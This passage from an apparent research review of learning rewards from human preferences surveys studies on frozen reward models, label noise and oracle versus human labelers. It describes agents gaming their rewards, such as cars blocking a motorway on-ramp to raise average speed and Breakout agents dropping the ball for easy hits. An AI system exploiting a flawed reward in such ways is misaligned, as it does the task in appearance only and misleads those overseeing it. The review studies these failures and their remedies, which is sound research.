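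This is a hypothesis, since McKinney and colleagues did not add the missing clips to see whether the new agents recovered. In their small gridworlds, longer training between labels did not significantly increase the failures. They also say it is unclear whether the failures on Atari have the same cause. Ibarz and colleagues collected more labels early in training than late and kept all of them, so a shortage of early clips is a less obvious explanation for the Atari failures.

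People who only want an agent for one fixed task can keep the original agent and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a method has learned a policy rather than a reward. A learned reward should also work for a new agent, such as one with a better learning algorithm. They recommend retraining as a standard test, which the 2017 study did not include and the 2018 study covered in half a page.

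### When is a fixed reward model good enough?

Reward models that receive no new labels don't always fail. In the 2018 test, the new agents collapsed in three of nine games. Tien and colleagues also found an exception in HalfCheetah, where, with 7,140 labels, a new agent reached 86 percent of the true return of an agent trained on the true reward. The reward model gave the two agents similar scores.

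With 52,326 labels, the new HalfCheetah agent did much worse, but this time the reward model was not the cause. It correctly ranked the agent trained on the true reward above the new agent, giving them returns of 816 and 191, but the new agent had failed to maximise the modelled reward. The researchers attribute the reward model's success to the simplicity of the task, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the model's inputs.

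This is consistent with the failures that McKinney and colleagues found on the same robot, because their worst reward models were trained mostly on good running, whereas the runs here ranged from expert to random. Training on a broad range of skill seems to be enough when one visible quantity determines the reward. It was not enough on Reacher, where the reward is also a short formula but the reward model could go wrong in more ways.

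*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models that were fitted before the agents were trained on them. The tasks were HalfCheetah, two other MuJoCo robots and motorway merging, each with 4,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. The method also uses the strength of each preference. A program puts the labelled pairs into random groups of 16 and ranks the pairs in each group by how much their true returns differ. The reward model learns to reproduce both this ranking and the labels.

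A ranking of 16 pairs can add as many as 44 bits to the 16 bits in the labels, and it supplies some of the information about the size of rewards that ordinary comparisons leave out. The resulting reward models were generally more accurate than ones fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the agents trained on them tended to do better. With five runs per setting, many differences fell within the margin of error. Kaufmann and colleagues compared two ways of fitting a reward, so the fact that one did better does not show that either came close to the true reward.

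An agent's success is not always evidence that its learned reward is good. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded behaviour, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros or a constant. On many of these datasets, agents did about as well as with the true reward, or better. Shin (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, also found that a trivial reward was enough on many of these benchmarks.

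Offline algorithms can do well even with a poor reward model, probably because they keep the agent close to the recorded actions. If most of the recordings show good behaviour, staying close to them is enough, and any reward model will look successful. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* finds that the reward does matter when the recordings show very varied behaviour or cover several tasks.

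A constant reward is therefore a useful control for any offline experiment. It would help interpret the near match with the true reward on Enduro in *Uni-RLHF*. The gap was large in Breakout, so the choice of reward clearly mattered there.

### Better comparisons

Since several reward functions fit the labels, one remedy is to collect comparisons that distinguish between them. In the feeding task, a few runs in which the spoon goes past the patient's mouth would show that further back is not always better. But it is hard to know in advance which runs are missing.

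Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small gridworld tasks with misleading clues to study this problem. In some, the agent must carry a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. In runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, so a reward model may reward standing still anywhere.

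Their method picks the run whose place in a ranking would reveal most about the reward model's weights. The judge then compares it with other runs until its place is clear. With 50 runs already ranked, this takes about six comparisons and yields a label for the new run against all 50. A run that stops in the wrong place ends up near the bottom, which contradicts the idea that calm water is good.

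With the same number of comparisons, the method had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning on all six tasks, though the lead was tiny on one where every method did badly. In a task with a row of lava cells to cross, it averaged 17.7 over five runs, compared with 8.7 for the ordinary method, mostly because fewer of its runs learned the wrong goal. Two other ways of choosing informative pairs, without the ranking, were often no better than the ordinary method. Chen and colleagues describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and they point out that mistakes by the judge could be a problem. A single wrong answer could misplace a run in the ranking and produce many wrong labels.

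Choosing comparisons well from a fixed collection helps only if some of them reveal which feature matters. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tried to learn without such comparisons by adding a short reason to each label. A simulated robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for picking up a cube, the larger one is always red, so no comparison shows whether size or colour matters. The label's added reason is that "the cube is larger".

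A language model converts the reason for a preference into a vector. The reward model represents each clip as a vector of the same dimension, splits it into a component parallel to the reason vector and a remainder, and learns to predict the preference from the parallel component alone. The table shows accuracy on the picking task in the experiments with two training tasks.

| Input | Reasons | Familiar colours | Swapped colours |
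|---|---|---|---|
| Measured positions and other quantities | No | 95% | 60% |
| Measured positions and other quantities | Yes | 99% | 82% |
| Images | No | 87% | 17% |
| Images | Yes | 98% | 71% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so a model that scores 17 percent has mostly learned to follow colour. Agents trained with the reasons were also more successful when the colours changed. The benefit varied by task. In the experiments with measured quantities, the version that did best overall was no better than a model without reasons on the cube-pulling task.

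Giving reasons takes extra work, but Hwang and colleagues found that most of the benefit on the picking task remained when only a quarter of the labels came with a reason. A program wrote both the labels and the reasons, and it always named the right feature. The results are averages over three runs, all in simulation.

### Averaging reward models and staying near the data

Another remedy is to assume that the reward model will be wrong in unfamiliar situations and try to make its errors less attractive to the agent. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents usually stayed there, so the labels contained little information about the outer room.

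In an experiment with 20 random seeds, some new agents with a single reward model did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing, because the reward model gave a high reward to some place in the outer room. With the average of five reward models, all new agents did at least as well as the originals. The original agents performed about the same with one reward model or five, so testing only them would not have shown the benefit of averaging.

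Averaging works here because the labels allow the models' errors to differ in the outer room. If the errors of five models are independent, the standard deviation of their average is 55 percent lower than one model's. In the earlier example with 100 unfamiliar situations, the highest-rated one would be overrated by 1.1 instead of 2.5. The real benefit is probably smaller, because models trained on the same labels share some errors. For example, all five could learn to reward moving the spoon back, and averaging would not remove that error.

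Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model for each game in their frozen-model test. Repeating that test with an ensemble would show whether averaging can prevent the collapses on Atari.

A more pessimistic approach lowers the reward wherever the reward model is likely to be wrong. Tien and colleagues trained another network to distinguish the training runs from the agent's runs and subtracted a penalty when the agent's behaviour looked unfamiliar. They tried four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 10, but none helped, and performance got even worse. The second network stayed fixed while the agent trained, so its errors gave the agent another way to raise its reward without doing the task.

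Penalties can also keep an agent close to a policy that people trust. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tested this on tasks where the trusted policy was mediocre, and the penalised agents did worse than agents trained with the paper's own method. Such a penalty discourages improvements as well as exploits, so it works best when the trusted policy is already good.

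### Labelling what the agent does now

Online labelling supplies comparisons from situations the agent currently encounters, which is why QPA also chooses its pairs from recent behaviour. Online labels correct overrated behaviour, which the agent can exploit, much better than underrated behaviour, because overrated behaviour soon appears in the labelled clips. The agent avoids behaviour that the reward model underrates, so few clips show it and the error may last. The agent can therefore still miss opportunities such as the tunnel in Breakout.

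Collecting new comparisons as the agent trains does not always prevent exploitation. Tien and colleagues first fitted a reward model to a fixed dataset and trained an agent on it. Then, in each of 50 rounds, they collected ten new runs from the latest agent, compared them with each other and with the old runs, and continued training both the reward model and the agent. The reward model still predicted comparisons very well, but the agent still performed poorly.

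This conflicts with the conclusion of Ibarz and colleagues that online labels prevent exploitation. The starting point may explain the difference. An agent that has already learned to exploit a reward model may be slow to stop, and the old comparisons may outweigh the new ones. In the 2017 and 2018 studies, the agent and the reward model developed together from an early stage. Starting the 50 rounds with an untrained agent would test this explanation.

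### Repairing a reward that people wrote

Comparisons can also correct a hand-written reward function. In one task in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the written reward for a fleet of self-driving cars is the average speed of traffic. The cars learn to block a motorway on-ramp, which keeps other vehicles from joining and slowing the traffic. In another task, a reward for pandemic policy leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause, and the agent keeps strict rules in place even when few people are infected.

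The method leaves the written reward as it is and fits a neural network that adds a correction to it:

1. An agent trains on the current corrected reward.
2. A simulated judge compares the agent's runs with runs from a reference policy, for example one that imitates human drivers.
3. The correction network trains on all the labels so far, and the next round begins.

If the agent exploits the written reward, its runs lose comparisons with the reference policy's runs, and the correction has to account for those results. Two extra terms in the loss limit the correction. One keeps it small for pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. The other applies to pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, and discourages changes to the better run's reward, so the correction mostly lowers the worse run's reward. This suits written rewards that give some behaviour too much reward, as in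 the traffic example.

Over three runs per task, the method matched or beat all the alternatives on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and small gridworld tasks. It usually needed fewer labels than learning a reward from scratch, although the two did equally well on traffic after the first two corrections. Without the extra loss terms, results were worse and much less stable. Even a random reference policy gave competitive results.

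*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also proves a limited guarantee that if the agent's policy stays the same after a correction, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. A worse policy would lose comparisons to the reference policy, so a reward that fits those labels would rank the reference policy higher. The agent's policy would then no longer be the best one under the corrected reward and would have to change.

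The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and ranks runs by how far they fall short of optimal play. It also assumes that the corrected reward fits every label and that the agent always finds the best policy for that reward. The experiments instead used noisy labels based on total reward, and deep reinforcement learning rarely finds the best policy. The guarantee holds only once the policy has stopped changing, which may be why longer training could still lower performance on the insulin task.

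## Would labels from people have given the same results?

In both studies, some agents learned from labels given by people. On most tasks they did about as well as agents trained on oracle labels, or somewhat worse, but on a few they did much better or much worse. People make mistakes, but it seems to have mattered more that they also reward things the score does not.

### The contractors and their instructions

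| | Christiano and colleagues | Ibarz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Contractors, except on Reacher and Cheetah | Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning |
| Labels | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | 6,800 or 3,400 per game |
| Expert demonstrations | None | Yes |
| Runs | One per task | One per game on the full schedule |

One of the researchers labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short.

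Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen", to judge each clip only by what it showed, and to ignore how the agent got into its situation, for example how many lives it had left. These instructions are close to the oracle's rule of adding up the reward inside each clip. The contractors played each Atari game for five minutes before labelling it.

The people labelling also received a short guide to good and bad behaviour for each task, which did not always match the true reward. The Breakout guide starts with hitting the ball, which earns no points. The BeamRider guide calls getting shot "very bad", although it doesn't lower the score. The Ant guide puts standing upright first and uses speed only to break ties. Some of the differences between people's labels and the oracle's therefore came from the researchers' instructions.

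### Better on Ant and Enduro, worse on Q\*bert

On the robot tasks, 700 human labels did roughly as well as 350 to 700 oracle labels, depending on the task. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels did as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 oracle labels.

Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the shortfall on Atari: contractors made mistakes, different contractors labelled the same run inconsistently, and they worked at uneven speeds, so too many labels could come from similar situations. Uneven speed would cause the same problem with an oracle whose labels arrived in bursts, so that reason doesn't depend on human judgement. On Hopper, one contractor who strayed from the schedule made the learning curve irregular.

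On Ant, the agent did better with the contractors' labels than with the oracle's, partly because the contractors preferred upright robots. This preference helped the agent more than the true reward's simple hand-written bonus for staying upright.

On Enduro, agents trained on oracle labels scored zero. Human contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, so the agent trained on their labels could start learning before its first overtake. It outperformed the agent trained on the true reward with the same kind of algorithm. Human labels can therefore give better results than oracle labels.

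On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge.

### Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong in 2018

The 2018 agents with human labels also learned from expert demonstrations, so the 2018 experiment did not repeat the 2017 test. Ibarz and colleagues compared these agents with others that learned from the same demonstrations and from oracle labels, without the automatic labels.

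Agents trained on human labels beat those trained on oracle labels only on Beamrider, probably because the human labels implicitly shaped the reward. They did clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about as well on most other games. In Pong, having more labels significantly improved agents trained on human labels, but not those trained on oracle labels.

Neither the success on Enduro nor the failure on Q\*bert recurred. The new learning algorithm could already learn Enduro from oracle labels, so human shaping could add less. On Q\*bert, the reward model fitted to human labels missed some differences, such as whether the agent had reached one new tile or two, which is consistent with the earlier suspicion about short clips. The model still agreed well with the score over 1,000 steps.

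Each game had only one run with human labels, compared with an average of three oracle runs, so a moderate gap on any single game could be luck. Human labels also arrived more slowly, which could have hurt the agents even if every label had been right.

### Mistakes or different goals?

Ibarz and colleagues observed mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of the human labels. To measure the effect of such mistakes, they trained agents using oracle labels with some wrong answers and kept everything else as in the human experiments. Error rates of 5 to 10 percent made little difference in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because so many comparisons in that game are ties that a few wrong labels can outweigh the few that show where the reward is.

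Mistakes therefore explain part of the poor result in Montezuma's Revenge, but not the results in Breakout and Pong. In those two games, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, and the agent learned to sometimes drop the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalized deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive.

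More labels average out random mistakes, but they don't correct for labelers who have a different goal. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, a clip with a point still wins 90 percent of its comparisons with a clip without one, so the reward model learns the right order but a smaller gap between them. If people consistently prefer hits to points, more labels only make the reward model rank hits higher more reliably.

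The guide for Breakout may have encouraged this preference, if the 2018 contractors received the same one. The Pong guide mentions only getting the ball past a paddle, so it would not have encouraged it. Labels from people don't always give worse results on Breakout, as the *Uni-RLHF* experiments with recorded play showed.

Ibarz and colleagues don't explain how they identified mistakes. If they counted every label that contradicts the score as a mistake, the 5 to 10 percent would include deliberate choices.

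People probably also make more mistakes on close pairs. *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (2026) measured this in image segmentation, where a program marks which parts of an image belong to which object. Twenty people and an oracle with access to the correct answer compared pairs of results. The people agreed with the oracle in 97 percent of cases when one result was clearly better, but in 84 percent when the two were almost equally good. A mistake on a close pair usually matters less, so a test that spreads mistakes evenly over all pairs may overstate the harm they do.

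### Simulated teachers with human failings

Lee and colleagues built the *B-Pref* benchmark because an oracle that never errs is unrealistic and collecting human labels is too slow for routine tests. They added one human-like flaw to the oracle at a time. In the table, G₁ and G₂ are the total true rewards of the two clips, H is the number of steps in a clip, and rₜ is the reward at step t.

| Teacher | Rule | Setting |
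|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Prefers clip 1 with probability exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)) | β = 1 |
| Myopic | Compares the sums of γᴴ⁻ᵗrₜ, so later steps count more | γ = 0.9 |
| Mistaken | Gives the opposite of the oracle's answer with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Skipping | Gives no label if both totals are below δ | δ grows with the agent's skill |
| Tie-giving | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than δ | δ grows with the agent's skill |

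The threshold δ is a tenth of the current policy's average reward per clip, so it is 2 for an agent that averages 20 per 50-step clip.

The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs. The mistaken teacher is just as likely to get an obvious case wrong as a close one. The myopic teacher puts about 65 percent of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip.

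Both algorithms in the benchmark, PEBBLE and the PPO version of the 2017 method, often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. Lee and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only in charts, and they don't discuss the myopic teacher separately. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, making 10 percent of the labels wrong did little harm in most games. The Atari agents had 6,800 labels and expert demonstrations, while the benchmark's walking robots had at most 2,000 labels and no demonstrations.

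On Quadruped-walk, agents learned more from both the skipping teacher and the tie-giving teacher than from the oracle. The skipping result seems to contradict Tien and colleagues, whose agents got far worse when the judge skipped pairs of poor runs, but the setups differ. The benchmark's threshold for skipping is low and rises with the agent's skill, so the teacher skips only clips that are much worse than the agent's usual play. The teacher also labels new behaviour throughout training, whereas Tien and colleagues used a fixed set of runs.

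Lee and colleagues also tried to protect the reward model against wrong labels by following the 2017 assumption that 10 percent of answers are random. The gains were marginal with the teacher that makes mistakes. However, they moved the labels towards 50 percent, while Christiano and colleagues moved the predictions. The difference matters when a wrong label contradicts a confident and correct prediction. If the better clip leads by 5 in learned reward, the wrong label's gradient with respect to that lead is 0.11 under the 2017 formula and 0.94 with the altered labels. The test therefore doesn't settle whether the 2017 formula protects against human mistakes.

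All these teachers still base their labels on the true reward. They can make mistakes, overlook early rewards or leave a comparison unlabeled, but they can't systematically favor hitting the ball over scoring a point. The benchmark therefore omits the kind of human error that spoiled the results in Breakout and Pong, while covering the kind that did little harm in most of the games in the 2018 study.

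### Fifty people for every comparison

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made the most careful comparison of human and oracle labels on robots. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Agents trained for 500,000 steps and received 1,000 labels in ten rounds, with the last round at step 190,000.

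The table shows the agents' true return as a share of what an agent trained on the true reward earned at the same stage, averaged over ten runs.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the last labels | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Until the last labels | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last labels | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last labels | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

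Agents trained with human labels and agents trained with oracle labels did almost equally well until step 190,000. After that, the agents with oracle labels did better, especially on standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people have trouble guiding an agent once its behaviour is close to the goal, because the differences become hard to judge.

The timing suggests another possible explanation, that reward models fitted to human labels hold up less well once the labels stop. From step 190,000 on, the agents trained on a frozen reward model, the condition that led to exploitation in the 2018 study. Further rounds of labels in the second half of training would show which explanation is right.

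After the first round, in which people and the oracle judged the same clips, agents trained on human labels did better than those trained on oracle labels. They reached 0.66 on standing, 0.87 on walking and 1.01 on running, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96. People and the oracle had given the same label in only 71, 75 and 58 percent of cases, respectively. The oracle never declared a tie in that round, so every tie people declared counts as a disagreement. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties explain the better scores, which fits the good results with the tie-giving teacher on Quadruped-walk.

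Taking the majority vote of fifty people removes most random errors, so careless mistakes can't explain much of the later gap. Agreement among the people rose from poor to moderate during training, while the agents trained on their labels fell behind. Using only the pairs with the most agreement didn't help on standing or walking.

The agent that people taught to walk ran instead, at times with both feet off the ground. This may not be the labelers' fault, since running satisfies the instructions they were given. Those instructions came from the 2017 study and were to favor movement to the right and, if that was roughly equal, height.

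### Is the best method with an oracle also the best with people?

Researchers mostly use oracles to compare methods, so what matters is whether the ranking carries over. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, found a case where it did not. They compared three reward models:

- The standard one scores each step by itself and adds up the scores, as in 2017.
- The second also takes earlier steps into account.
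- Preference Transformer does this too, and learns to give some moments in a clip more weight than others.

The table shows average scores over eight runs for agents trained on recorded behaviour with rewards from each model. Scores are on the usual scale for each group of tasks.

| Tasks | Labels | Standard | With history | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | Oracle | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
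| Ant in a maze | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopper and Walker | Oracle | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Hopper and Walker | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | Oracle | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |
| Robot arm | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

On Hopper and Walker, Preference Transformer showed no clear advantage over the standard model with oracle labels, but it led by 21 points with human labels. Scores varied a lot between runs on one of the Hopper data sets, so the small differences between models with oracle labels mean little, though the lead with human labels is large enough to take seriously.

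Kim and colleagues also compared the labels themselves and described the disagreement between people and the oracle as quite high on all tasks. In one pair of clips from the maze, the oracle preferred the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal, although the robot had flipped over, while the person preferred the other clip.

The researchers in this study labeled the clips themselves, following instructions that deliberately included criteria the true reward doesn't measure. For Walker, they marked down abnormal gaits such as walking on one leg, even if the robot got further. Lee and colleagues had found that this gait can earn the maximum true reward on a similar task. When a person's label for such a clip conflicts with the true reward, the label is right, but an evaluation based on the true reward counts it as an error.

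### Newer human labels

Human labels can contradict the true reward more often than coin flips, which would contradict it about half the time. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60 and 55 percent of human labels contradicted the true reward in two data sets where a simulated hand manipulates a pen. The paper treats these contradictions as noise. In a test with artificial noise on a four-legged robot, all the methods got worse as the share of wrong labels approached 50 percent.

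*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes a public set of human labels for the pen tasks, with 100 pairs per data set, from domain experts who followed specific criteria. If these are the same labels, "noise" may be the wrong word, because the experts may have consistently judged something that the reward doesn't measure. With only 100 pairs, even 60 percent agreement with the reward is also hard to distinguish from chance.

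Labels from a crowd can also conflict because people disagree with one another. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, argue that a single reward model averages incompatible standards, and that the same person may judge the same pair differently on another day. Their reward model contains four sub-models, and another network sets the weight of each for a given clip. It had the highest average score on each of three groups of tasks, though no method was best on every task.

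The weights depend on the clip, not on who labelled it, so the model makes the same prediction for two people even if they disagree about a pair. It can learn that people tend to judge falls by one standard and fast runs by another, but it can't learn that one person cares about speed and another about smoothness.

### When can an oracle stand in for people?

There are strong practical reasons to use oracle labels. Metcalf and colleagues needed about 280,000 individual answers to train agents on three tasks. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, this would take more than 370 hours of work. Testing a second method would require new labels for the clips its agents produced. An oracle can label every run of every variant by the same standard, without this human work.

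Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using oracles to develop methods and test their parts, but warn that the conclusions may not hold with human labels late in training. Kim and colleagues warn more generally that such tests can mislead. The two positions are compatible. If an agent can learn a task from the true reward but fails with oracle labels, the method has a fault that better labels won't fix. A ranking of reward models is less likely to carry over to human labels, because a reward model also has to cope with the way people judge, which oracle labels don't test.

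Researchers still rely mainly on oracles. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only oracle labels. Based on a side test with crowd labels, the paper suggests that such labels mix several patterns of preference, which may be difficult for the tested algorithms to capture. It leaves labels from several people to future work.

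Human labels also need a different way of scoring the result. If people teach an agent something the true reward leaves out, that reward can't measure whether they succeeded. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of trained maze agents by eye, without knowing which reward model had trained each one, and preferred those trained with Preference Transformer. The judges were again the researchers, so a stronger test would use people who had no part in designing the method.
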